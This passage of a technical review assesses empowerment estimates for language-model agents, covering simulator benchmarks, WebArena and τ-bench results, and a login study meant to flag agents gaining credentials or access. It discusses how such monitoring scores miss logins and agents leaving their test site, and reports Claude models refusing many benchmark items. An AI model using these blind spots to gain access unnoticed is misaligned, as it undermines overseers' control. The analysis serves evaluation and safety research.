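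*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models more recently. It gave 20 models 1,632 histories from code, business tools, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each history ended in an action, and the test compared the response a model predicted with the result of executing that action. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1 percent. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft an item, but the action failed because earlier turns had used up a quota, which the final action alone did not reveal.

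The average score was 43.5 percent when the action changed nothing and 5.1 percent when it changed objects beyond those it named. For example, removing a user from a group may change that user's access to hundreds of files that the command doesn't mention. However, most items in this category were long artificial audits in which the answer depended on hidden values from hundreds of turns earlier, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong. The 5.1 percent therefore doesn't measure how accurately simulators would predict the effects of an ordinary permission change.

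Specialised training did not guarantee a better result. The Qwen team trained its simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, in seven kinds of agent environment and released it in June 2026. It scored 14.5 percent and came 15th. A simulator from Patronus AI, the company behind the benchmark, scored 5.2 percent. Saban and colleagues did not test the model that Qwen-AgentWorld was built on, so it is unclear from the score how much the training helped.

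Refusals would be a particular problem for safety monitoring. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 675 of the items, and three other Claude models declined between 668 and 1,309, nearly always because of safeguards against cyberattacks. If a simulator won't predict what happens after a login is stolen, the table has no outcomes for the action of most interest, and dropping that action from the calculation would make the agent's options look more harmless than they are.

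These studies all score a prediction against one real outcome, so they don't test whether repeated predictions give each outcome as often as it really occurs. Huang and colleagues turned random sampling off, and Saban and colleagues made one main request per item. To test this, a researcher could host an environment, carry out each candidate action many times from a restored state, and compare the results with the simulated outcomes. Tower of Hanoi would be a good first test because its moves have fixed results. A researcher could check all 486 combinations of arrangement and instruction and compare the empowerment computed from the simulator with the exact value.

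### Asking a model for a rating

Song and colleagues also tested whether a language model could judge empowerment directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and a summary of the transitions recorded in each state, and asked it to score each state from 0 to 10. The summary included how often the agent had been in the state, how many different actions it had taken there, how many different states had followed, and a few examples. They report that the model overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25 and conclude that language models lack the grounding needed for accurate estimates.

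The factor is not a valid measure of error, because the ratings and the reference values have different units. In the prompt, a rating of 0 to 2 means minimal influence and 9 to 10 means almost complete control, while the reference values are in bits. The paper describes no conversion between the two scales, and the size of the factor suggests that there was none. A rating of 3 out of 10, which the prompt describes as weak influence, is 22 times the average reference value in Gridworld (0.134) and 10 times the average in Tower of Hanoi (0.295).

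The prompt also made low numbers unlikely. Its example of a Gridworld state lists four actions, so a single action can carry at most 2 bits of information, but the scores it gives as good examples are 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15. Although these were meant to show the desired number of decimal places, a model that took them as typical values would have given ratings far above the 2-bit limit.

The language model is prompted to estimate potential empowerment, but the reference values measure effective empowerment, so even a perfect answer in bits would often be higher than the reference.

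Song and colleagues' explanation that the model confuses a variety of outcomes with control may still be right. A fair test would check whether states with higher ratings also have higher reference values, since the choice of units doesn't affect their order. It should include states where outcomes vary by chance, because a judge that only counts different outcomes would rate them too highly. Another option would be to give the model the full table of transitions and ask it to calculate empowerment in bits, though a short program does the same calculation exactly.

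### Using likelihoods to estimate a programmer's empowerment

Ellis and colleagues use a language model to estimate how predictable a programmer's next token is. They use the token's entropy as an upper limit on the information it carries about the later program. This entropy is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over all the tokens the programmer might write, where $p$ is the probability of each. Ellis and colleagues replace this average with a single value, $-\log_2\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability for the token that appears in the recorded program.

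One sample can be far from the average. If the programmer writes one token 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Even if the language model's probabilities are perfect, a single sample gives 0.15 bits for the common token and 3.32 bits for the rare one. Wrong probabilities can only raise the average over many samples, so the upper limit holds on average but not for each sample.

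The method uses these values to decide how much text an assistant should complete. It takes the longest stretch of the recorded program for which $-\log_2$ of the combined probability stays below a threshold $\eta$. In the simulated experiments $\eta$ was 0.32, equivalent to a combined probability of 80 percent. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the combined probability is 81 percent after three tokens and 41 percent after four, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the less predictable fourth to the programmer.

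Ellis and colleagues tested this with 18 people, using a much looser threshold of 4, or a combined probability of 6.25 percent. Each participant spent 15 minutes on a programming problem with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one limited to suggestions of 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 percent) said they would prefer to use the trained assistant (p = 0.015). The p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The trained assistant's suggestions were more relevant according to 61 percent of participants, but this could easily have been a chance result (p = 0.24).

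Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other assistant's. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. The study supports the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It didn't measure whether participants had more influence over the finished program, and an assistant trained only to make short, infrequent suggestions might have done as well.

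The empowerment in this method is the programmer's. The probabilities are for the programmer's next token, and the assistant's task is to take over the parts where the programmer has little to decide. Ellis and colleagues mention the risk that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment instead could produce a power-seeking agent.

Applying the same calculation to an agent's own commands would give an upper limit on the agent's effective empowerment, and would take little compute if the model's probabilities are available. But the limit would often be loose, as with an agent whose random searches all return the same error page.

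Reasoning also makes it harder to measure how varied an agent's commands are. An agent that has just written "I will now log in" will almost certainly issue the login command, so the entropy calculated after that sentence is close to 0. But the effective empowerment in a state depends on how varied the agent's possible commands are before it writes any reasoning. To estimate that, a researcher has to rerun the agent's reasoning many times from the same state and count how often it chooses each command.

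## Whether estimated empowerment tracks task performance

Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a way to evaluate agents when nobody has written any tasks. This requires that agents with higher estimated empowerment also do better when tasks are available. The researchers support this link with a theorem about average reward and with experiments in two games, on four websites and with customer-service tools. The link between empowerment and reward is clear in the games but much weaker on the websites and with the tools. The theorem doesn't apply to websites because they don't meet its conditions.

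### The theorem about average reward

The theorem comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, where Myers and colleagues used it to argue that an assistant that raises a person's empowerment also helps that person earn reward. It states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is effective empowerment added up over a whole run, with later steps counting less. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. $J$ is the agent's average reward over many possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones, and $e$ is about 2.718.

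Rearranging gives $J\ge e\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}/\beta$, so empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward. Low empowerment does not imply low reward, because an agent's average reward can exceed this bound.

The floor depends on $\beta$, which nobody has measured for these agents. For example, the estimate for GPT-4o on WebArena's shop administration site is 0.455 bits, or 0.316 nats. If every step of a long run contributed that much, the total at a discount factor of 0.9 would be 3.16 nats and the floor would be $4.83/\beta$. That is 0.97 if $\beta$ is 5, 0.10 if it is 50 and 0.01 if it is 500. The same empowerment therefore guarantees less reward for an agent that chooses well than for one that chooses badly, and the theorem can't be used to rank two agents whose $\beta$ may differ.

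### The theorem's assumptions on a website

The theorem averages over goals that assign random rewards to every state of the environment. On a shopping site, a cart with 37 printers in it would earn as much reward, on average, as a correctly placed order. Real users care about a tiny fraction of the possible states, and many WebArena tasks reward a correct answer rather than any state of the site.

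The agent must also be noisily rational, meaning it picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward it can expect after that action. The more reward a mistake would lose, the less often such an agent makes it. A language model agent also makes systematic mistakes. It may click the same dead link ten times or misread a price the same way on every run, however much reward it loses.

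The third assumption is that the agent could reach every state from the start. An ordinary customer can't reach most states of a shop's database, because they require an administrator's account.

Finally, the result holds only when the discount factor is close to 1, so that the average future state is very far ahead. A single action then no longer affects where the agent will be, because the far future depends only on how the agent behaves in the long run. The action still predicts the far future, but only by revealing which goal the agent is pursuing. At a discount factor of 0.9, the average future state is nine steps ahead, so the estimate also includes the direct effects of each action.

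The proof also needs a stronger assumption about reachable states, because its argument about the far future fails if early choices are permanent. Suppose an agent starts in the hall with four doors, and each door leads to a different room that it can never leave. With $\beta=1$, the agent has only a mild preference for better rooms, so over many goals it uses all four doors equally often. Its effective empowerment is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, and the left side of the inequality is 1.18. The right side can't exceed 0.37, because average reward can't exceed 1. So the inequality is false, even though the agent could reach every room from the start.

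In Song and colleagues' version, the average reward includes a bonus for varied behaviour. In this example, the bonus raises the right side to at most 0.88, which is still too low. Some of the reward the theorem guarantees is therefore also unrelated to tasks.

Websites have many irreversible actions of this kind, such as placing an order, sending an email or deleting an account. The theorem gives a reason to look for a link between empowerment and performance, but only experiments can show whether the link exists.

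### Results in the games

The games come much closer to these assumptions. Each run had a random goal, and in Tower of Hanoi an agent can reach every arrangement of the disks and undo every move.

Song and colleagues changed one feature of the agent at a time and compared its estimated empowerment with its mean discounted reward, in which a success counts for less the more steps it took. The largest effect came from removing the instruction to reason before acting. Empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi. (The paper describes these as decreases of 99 and 65 percent, but the printed values give about 95 and 69 percent.)

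Giving agents a memory of the previous three steps raised their estimated empowerment in Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits and also raised reward. When Song and colleagues checked EELMA against counting in this game, its average was 0.07 bits too low, so a difference of 0.1 bits is not much larger than its known error. The error would cancel out in the comparison only if it were the same for agents with and without memory.

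Among the open models, larger versions of Qwen2.5 had higher empowerment, across five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no clear pattern with size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above GPT-4o-mini in both empowerment and reward, and the commercial models generally scored above the open ones.

Across all these variations, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward. This is the best evidence for the measure, because every agent faced the same environment and the same distribution of goals. But the comparison includes agents that could barely play. An agent that keeps walking into boxes has empowerment and reward close to zero, and a few such agents are enough to produce a strong correlation. The share of legal moves might predict reward just as well, and a researcher could calculate it without training a network.

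Empowerment and reward also fell when Song and colleagues made the games harder by increasing the number of boxes on a four-by-four board from four to seven and the number of disks from three to five. They suggest that people who understand the rules would keep their empowerment as the game grows, but they didn't test any people.

A fall in empowerment is more likely to reflect the agent's play when disks are added in Tower of Hanoi than when boxes are added in the other game. Going from four boxes to seven reduces the empty squares around the agent from 11 to 8, which would change any player's options. In Tower of Hanoi, the player has three legal moves whenever the disks are on more than one rod, regardless of the number of disks. But EELMA may also become less accurate as the number of disk arrangements grows from 27 to 243.

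### Results on WebArena

Song and colleagues tested four models on copies of GitLab (a site for sharing code), Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration site. The rewards cover only the original tasks. The table shows the three models whose individual values the paper lists.

| Site | Model | Successes / runs | Discounted reward | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 20 / 180 | 0.032 | 0.42 bits |
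| GitLab | GPT-4o | 26 / 180 | 0.063 | 0.51 bits |
| GitLab | o3 | 22 / 181 | 0.035 | 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 5 / 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 15 / 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| Reddit | o3 | 18 / 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o-mini | 17 / 182 | 0.046 | 0.36 bits |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o | 27 / 182 | 0.069 | 0.46 bits |
| Shop administration | o3 | 31 / 182 | 0.060 | 0.36 bits |
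| Shop | GPT-4o-mini | 29 / 187 | 0.070 | 0.50 bits |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 24 / 187 | 0.066 | 0.69 bits |
| Shop | o3 | 28 / 187 | 0.059 | 0.55 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on every site and the highest discounted reward on every site except the shop. Song and colleagues report strong correlations between empowerment and discounted reward, from 0.83 to 0.94, for GitLab, Reddit and shop administration. They label these values with the symbol for a rank correlation.

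A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. With four models and no ties, its possible values are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, so it can't be 0.83 or 0.94. On GitLab and Reddit it can't exceed 0.8, because GPT-4o-mini had higher empowerment than o3 but lower reward, and adding Qwen2.5-32B as a fourth model doesn't change that.

For the three models in the table, the figures do match an ordinary correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The next table gives that correlation and the true rank correlations for the same models.

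| Site | Ordinary correlation with discounted reward | Rank correlation with discounted reward | Rank correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop administration | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shop | −0.11 | −0.5 | −1 |

The first column reproduces both ends of the published range, so the authors probably left out Qwen and mislabelled the statistic. Rank correlations over six points could also be 0.83 and 0.94, but the paper describes only four models on each site.

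With only three points, a strong correlation can arise by chance. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, about 22 percent of samples of three will show a correlation of at least 0.94 in either direction, and about 37 percent will show one of at least 0.83. Most of the agreement here comes from GPT-4o being well ahead of the other two models on both measures.

### Discounting and the success rate

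The choice of discounted reward as the performance measure also matters a great deal. Over all four sites, o3 solved 99 tasks, GPT-4o 92 and GPT-4o-mini 71, out of 655 runs each. Although o3 solved the most, its average empowerment was 0.42 bits, the same as GPT-4o-mini's and lower than GPT-4o's 0.59.

Song and colleagues explain that o3 needed more steps than GPT-4o to reach its goals, which lowers its discounted reward. This was true on three of the sites, but on GitLab o3's successful runs averaged 15.4 steps, compared with 18.3 for GPT-4o.

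Across the 12 combinations of model and site in the table, empowerment has a rank correlation of 0.43 with discounted reward and 0.10 with the plain success rate. These figures are rough, since each success rate is based on between 5 and 31 solved tasks. But they suggest that if empowerment tracks anything on these sites, it tracks speed more than the ability to finish a task, which would make sense for a measure that gives most weight to the next few pages. Speed matters to some users, but someone who wants to know what an agent can do will usually care more about whether it succeeds.

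Across all 16 combinations of model and site, including Qwen's, Song and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.39 between estimated empowerment and discounted reward. Unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. This calculation treats the 16 points as independent, although the same four models appear on every site. The correlation also mixes differences between agents with differences between sites. If one site has both more varied pages and easier tasks, it will raise the correlation without showing that better agents have higher empowerment.

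### The flat result in the shop

In the shop, agents with higher empowerment did not earn more reward. GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment of the three models but the fewest successes. Song and colleagues suggest that agents already had enough control over the site and instead had difficulty reasoning about numbers, such as when working out a price range.

This is plausible, because the estimate doesn't reflect which answer an agent submits. But they offered the explanation after seeing the result. It could be tested by separating tasks that ask for an answer from tasks that ask for a change to the site. If the explanation is right, empowerment should predict success better on the tasks that ask for a change, including those on the other three sites.

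If the explanation is right, the measure can replace a benchmark only when researchers already know that an agent's main difficulty is getting around the environment. Finding that out usually requires tasks with known answers.

### The runs that left the test site

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about the same estimated empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model leaving the test environment in 43 of its 106 runs. Every other model left less than half as often.

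They describe the effect in two ways that have different implications for the measure. In their results, they say the visits artificially inflate the estimate. In discussing the method's limitations, they say the agent has genuine control that is irrelevant to its task.

The estimate clearly failed as a measure of capability. The agent was confused about which Reddit to use, and its wandering gave it an estimate about as high as those of models that did better.

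The estimate may have been right as a measure of influence, because an agent that can visit any web address has more possible futures than one confined to a copy of a single site. Effective empowerment does not account for whether those futures are useful or permitted. Someone worried about an agent escaping from its test environment would want the measure to include this wider reach.

The evidence that outside visits explain Qwen's high score is incomplete. About a fifth of these visits (49) were to blank pages, which suggests browser trouble rather than an ability to reach more sites. More than half were to one site, and repeated visits to the same place add little variety. Song and colleagues also don't report an estimate without the 43 runs. If the estimate stayed the same without them, the outside visits would not explain Qwen's high score.

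Even if the estimate did reflect wider reach, it was a poor way to detect runs that left the site. Two-fifths of the runs did so, yet Qwen's average was unremarkable compared with the other models'. Checking addresses against a list of permitted ones would have caught all of them.

### Results on customer-service tools

Song and colleagues also used τ-bench, which tests agents on serving customers by calling functions, for example to look up or change a booking. They ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

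In the airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and discounted reward did too. With only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The best model solved 17 tasks (34 percent) and the worst solved 14 (28 percent). An agent may be able to pass some of these tasks by doing very little, since even a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded at least 28 percent of the time.

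In the retail tasks, the relationship reversed, and smaller models tended to have higher empowerment and lower reward. The models solved only 3 to 7 percent of the tasks. According to Song and colleagues, the smaller models invented many different invalid calls and received many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

For example, suppose an agent picks with equal probability among four functions that don't exist, and each error message repeats the function's name. The next text then reveals which call the agent made, so it carries 2 bits of information about that choice, although none of the calls did anything. If the outcome were defined as the contents of the retailer's database, the correct value would be 0. Calculating empowerment from the database would therefore be a natural remedy, and it is fairly easy in a test environment like this one. Song and colleagues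 instead advise caution when every model performs close to the minimum.

That advice is hard to follow when there are no task scores, which is the situation they designed the measure for. A researcher without scores can't tell whether the agents are performing close to the minimum, and the high retail estimates would have looked like evidence that the agents were capable.

According to the lay summary on the conference page, empowerment "reliably predicts" performance in web browsing and customer service. The customer service evidence comes from three models tested on two sets of tasks. Their order by estimated empowerment matched their order by performance on one set but not on the other.

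### Comparison with simpler measures of variety

High empowerment might only mean that an agent does many different things. To test this, Song and colleagues calculated five simpler statistics from the same runs and compared each with discounted reward. One of these, visitation entropy, measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits across states. Another, the unique-state ratio, measures how rarely it returns to a state.

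| Measure | Rank correlation, τ-bench (6 points) | Rank correlation, WebArena (16 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Unique-state ratio | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Run length | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

Empowerment has the highest positive correlation in both columns. In τ-bench, the better models made fewer distinct calls, so they tended to score lower than the worse models on measures of variety. Empowerment is designed not to count variety that an agent's actions don't control, which may explain some of its advantage.

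The advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. On WebArena, the unique-state ratio predicts reward almost as strongly as empowerment, but in the opposite direction, since agents that returned to earlier pages did better. The relationship reverses in τ-bench, so nobody could use the ratio to predict reward without knowing the direction beforehand. With 16 data points, the gap between 0.39 and 0.16 could also easily be due to chance.

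The τ-bench correlation of 0.71 provides little evidence that estimated empowerment can be used to compare agents, because a difference between the airline and retail tasks could produce a correlation that high. Suppose all three airline results ranked above all three retail results on both measures. The pooled correlation would then be 0.77 even if the two measures ranked the airline results in the same order and the retail results in opposite orders. Song and colleagues call the pooled value descriptive for this reason.

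None of the five statistics measures whether actions work. The share of commands that the site or tool accepts would be a stronger baseline, because it would fall when an agent invents function calls, which made EELMA's estimates misleading in the retail tasks.

### The age of the models

The newest model in these experiments is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. No estimates for later models appear to have been published, although the code for EELMA is public.

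Newer models could strengthen or weaken the link between estimated empowerment and task performance. In the WebArena experiments, no agent solved more than 18 percent of the tasks on any site, so the comparison covers only agents that usually fail. Agents that usually succeed might end up in more varied places because their goals require it, or they might waste fewer actions and settle on one good route, which would make their behaviour less varied. The low empowerment estimates for o3, the only model in the WebArena group trained to reason at length before acting, give some reason to expect the link to weaken, but one model is too little evidence to be sure.

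### What attaining goals implies about empowerment

In a preprint from November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from an agent's ability to attain goals and ask what that ability implies about its empowerment. They write about a person using a machine, but the mathematics applies to any agent whose goals an observer doesn't know.

Suppose the agent has one of $N$ equally likely goals, and no outcome satisfies two of them. An observer who watches the run guesses that the agent wanted whatever it attained. If the agent attains each goal with probability $c$, the guess is right at least that often. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum amount of information. For $c$ of at least $1/N$, the outcome must reveal at least

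$$B=\log_2N-h(c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

bits about the goal, where $h(c)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $c$. For four goals, the minimum is as follows.

| Chance of attaining each goal | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

This information about the goal is the goal revelation discussed earlier, which can't exceed the information in the agent's actions or the potential empowerment of the situation. The full chain is

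$$B\le I(\text{goal};\text{run})\le I(\text{actions}\to\text{run})\le\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}.$$

The term with the arrow is the total information that flows from the agent's actions to later states over the run. The last term is the potential empowerment of the starting state over the same number of steps. Low potential empowerment can rule out success across several goals. For example, if it is only 1 bit, no agent can reach each of four goals 90 percent of the time.

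According to the preprint, the language model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations under the direction of one author, who then revised the prose. The chain rests on two established results, Fano's inequality and a theorem by Massey about channels with feedback, and it held in all 50,000 states of a simulation.

### Why high empowerment doesn't guarantee success

The chain doesn't work in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four rooms, each a possible goal, and a board of seven switches. The agent has three steps.

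On one setting of the machine, the switches work but all the doors are blocked. At each step the agent can flip one of the seven switches or leave them alone, so it has eight distinguishable choices. Potential empowerment is $3\log_2 8=9$ bits, but the agent can't attain any of its goals.

In the other setting, the doors work but the switches don't. The agent can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay where it is. That makes 13 possible runs, so the potential empowerment is $\log_2 13=3.70$ bits. This is far lower than in the useless setting, even though the agent can attain every goal here with certainty.

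EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which would get this case right if the agent only tried to enter the rooms. Its attempts would carry 2 bits of information if the doors worked and none if they were blocked, because they would then have no effect. But an agent that gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random would have high effective empowerment and still attain nothing. The runs in which Qwen wandered around the real Reddit are similar.

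The effective measure also fails for the rewired interface discussed earlier. If an agent has two goals and attains whichever one it pursues 90 percent of the time, its actions carry 0.9 bits of information. They still carry 0.9 bits after the two outcomes are swapped, even though the agent then never attains the goal it pursues.

This seems to contradict the theorem of Myers and colleagues, in which empowerment guarantees some reward, but their theorem relies on two assumptions. They spread goals over every state, so any influence would be useful to the agent, including influence over the positions of the switches. They also assume a noisily rational agent, which would notice the swapped outcomes and choose accordingly. An agent on a website usually has a few specific goals and may not understand how the site works, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

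The chain sets no minimum for the figures in the WebArena table, because it counts information over a whole run, while EELMA reports an average per step. A perfect choice among four goals needs 2 bits in total. Spread evenly, that is 0.5 bits a step over four steps and 0.1 over twenty.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove the general form of the problem from the hall with four doors. If an agent always responds the same way to the same goal and history, its actions carry no information once the goal is known.

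Their simulation suggests how much agreement to expect in favourable conditions. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence was useless, and the agent always chose the action most likely to attain its goal. Potential empowerment and the minimum $B$, which rises with the chance of attaining goals, ranked two states from the same environment in the same order about 79 percent of the time.

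The state with the highest potential empowerment was also the state whose outcomes revealed most about the goal in 58 percent of environments. The state whose outcomes revealed most about the goal had the highest $B$ in 42 percent of environments. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. These comparisons used exact calculations and a perfectly rational agent. On a website, there is also estimation error, influence that is useless for the task, and agents that misunderstand what they are doing.

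## Whether the estimates flag actions that gain credentials, permissions or funds

The claim that empowerment measures power rests mainly on one case study by Song and colleagues, in which an agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration site. Valid entries scored higher than invalid ones. But the score measures how much an action changes what happens next, not how many new options the agent gains.

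### The login study

WebArena normally logs agents in automatically. Song and colleagues switched this off for the shop's administration site and ran the 182 original tasks. Before it could start a task, an agent had to open a page of usernames and passwords, go to the login form and type in the right pair. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step did this in 137 of the 182 runs (75 percent). GPT-4o-mini with the same memory never did in 182 runs, and neither did GPT-4o without memory in 20 runs. Memory helps because the login form doesn't show the password, so an agent that receives only the current page no longer has the password when it reaches the form.

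Song and colleagues then calculated the state-action empowerment of every username and password that GPT-4o typed.

| What the agent typed | Entries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 bits |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 bits |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 bits |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 bits |
| All valid entries | 702 | 0.365 bits |
| All invalid entries | 287 | −0.127 bits |

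The difference between valid and invalid entries is statistically significant for passwords and for all entries together (p < 0.001). It is not significant for usernames (p = 0.32), but 22 invalid entries are too few to rule out a real difference. Averaging the entries within each run first also gives a significant difference, with 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 for invalid ones. This comparison is fairer because a run with many failed attempts counts only once.

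The combined figures exaggerate the gap between valid and invalid entries. The gap is 0.278 bits for usernames and 0.362 bits for passwords, but 0.492 bits for the two combined. Usernames scored higher than passwords in general, and they make up 65 percent of the valid entries but 8 percent of the invalid ones. This difference in mix accounts for at least 0.13 bits of the combined gap.

A password entry also counts as valid based on what the agent typed, whether or not it then logged in. The agent typed a valid password 244 times but logged in on only 137 runs, so at least 107 of these entries didn't lead to a run's first login. The agent may have retyped the password before submitting the form, or logged in more than once.

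Song and colleagues present the study as a way to detect an agent "accessing more resources than intended", and they describe the page of passwords as hidden. But in their published prompt, they give the agent the page's address and tell it that the page contains credentials for the sites. The agent also needed to log in to do its task. Its access was therefore authorised, so the study tests whether the score responds to a login, but not whether it identifies an unauthorised one.

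The study also doesn't show that a login would stand out from the agent's other actions. On the ordinary version of the same site, GPT-4o averaged 0.455 bits over all its actions, more than twice the average for a valid password. This comparison is rough, because the two versions of the site differ and the estimator's leftover constants may differ as well. But someone who looked only at the highest-scoring actions in a run could easily miss the login.

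### What the score for one action measures

State-action empowerment compares the futures that follow an action with the futures one would expect before knowing the action:

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a)=\sum_{s_*}P(s_*\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}.$$

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm uses the same quantity, $D(a)$, to determine which actions to make more likely. Its average over the agent's actions in a state is the agent's effective empowerment in that state. Song and colleagues' printed formula for a single action averages a quantity that is already an average over actions, but their estimator, applied to one action, approximates this divergence.

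Suppose an agent at a login form enters a valid password with probability $p$. A valid entry takes it to a menu, from which it opens one of eight pages with equal probability. An invalid entry leaves it at the login form for the next two steps. Two steps after a valid entry, each of the eight pages has a probability of ⅛. Before anyone knows what the agent typed, the probability of each page is $p/8$. The ratio is $1/p$ for every page, so the score is

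$$\mathcal{E}(s,\text{valid})=\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

The number of pages has cancelled out. After an invalid entry, the probability of still being at the login form rises from $1-p$ to 1, so

$$\mathcal{E}(s,\text{invalid})=\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

| Chance of a valid entry | Score for a valid entry | Score for an invalid entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
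| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |

The scores depend on how unusual the entry is, so they would be the same whether the password opened one page or eight thousand. An agent that almost always enters the right password scores close to zero for logging in and over 3 bits for a typing mistake.

A similar limit applies to every action. The futures one expects beforehand include those that follow this action, in proportion to how often the agent takes it. The ratio in the formula therefore can't exceed one divided by the action's probability, and

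$$\mathcal{E}(s,a)\le\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that copies every password it finds has a low score for copying passwords, because that is what anyone would expect it to do.

The score also doesn't distinguish gaining options from losing them. Suppose an agent deletes its own account in one run out of eight, and nothing else it does has the same result. The deletion scores 3 bits. Creating a new administrator account would score the same if the agent did it equally often and the result was equally distinctive.

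### Where the new options appear

The gain from a login appears instead in the change in the empowerment of the agent's state. In the example with an even chance of a valid entry, the agent has 1 bit of effective empowerment at the login form, looking one step ahead. At the menu it has 3 bits, because it chooses evenly among eight pages. A valid entry therefore raises its empowerment by 2 bits, while an invalid entry leaves it unchanged. With 64 pages the rise would be 5 bits, so this change does depend on how much the password gives access to.

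For the login study, Song and colleagues report scores only for the typing actions. Comparing the login form with the administration menu in the same recordings would more directly test their claim that a logged-in agent controls more of the site.

Even that comparison could miss the access an agent gains by logging in. If the agent opens only the orders page every time it logs in, its effective empowerment at the menu is 0 bits. The login then appears to lower its empowerment by 1 bit, although its potential empowerment at the menu is still 3 bits.

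### What else could explain the login result

Of the passwords GPT-4o entered, 48 percent were valid. If all the entries had come from the same state and led to entirely separate futures, valid passwords would have scored 1.06 bits and invalid ones 0.94. The actual averages were much lower, but the gap between them was three times as large.

Retries could explain part of this. Suppose again that half the entries are valid and that a valid entry always leaves the agent logged in at the later step. After an invalid entry, the agent tries again and is logged in by the later step 60 percent of the time, so overall it is logged in 80 percent of the time. A valid entry then scores $\log_2(1/0.8)=0.32$ bits and an invalid one 0.15 bits. The invalid entry scores less because the agent usually ends up logged in anyway.

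With retries, valid entries don't always score higher than invalid ones. If 90 percent of entries are valid and everything else stays the same, a valid entry scores 0.06 bits and an invalid one 0.92. A more reliable agent could therefore reverse the published result while gaining the same access.

The scores for usernames are harder to explain as a gain in access. Valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords, even though a username alone gives no access. Song and colleagues suggest that the password matters more because a valid username has no effect without it. This could explain why valid and invalid usernames didn't differ significantly, but not why valid usernames had the highest average score.

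One possibility is that a valid username shows that the agent has read the page of credentials, so a login in the next few steps is likely even though typing the username didn't cause it. Another is that the next observation contains the exact username, because browsers normally display usernames but mask passwords. The estimator could then easily match the action with its result.

The estimator's error is also large enough to affect this comparison. A divergence can't be negative, so the average of −0.152 bits for invalid passwords must be at least 0.152 bits too low. The estimated gap of 0.362 bits between valid and invalid passwords is correct if both averages have the same error, but the true gap is at most 0.210 bits if the average for valid passwords has no error. There is no reason to assume that the errors are equal, because the leftover constants in contrastive learning can differ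 from one action to another.

Retraining the estimator with shuffled actions would show how much of the gap is an artefact. A researcher could rule out the effect of retries by restoring the site to the same login form many times, entering valid and invalid passwords in fixed proportions, and recording each result before the agent tries again.

### Passwords that exist only in the agent's context

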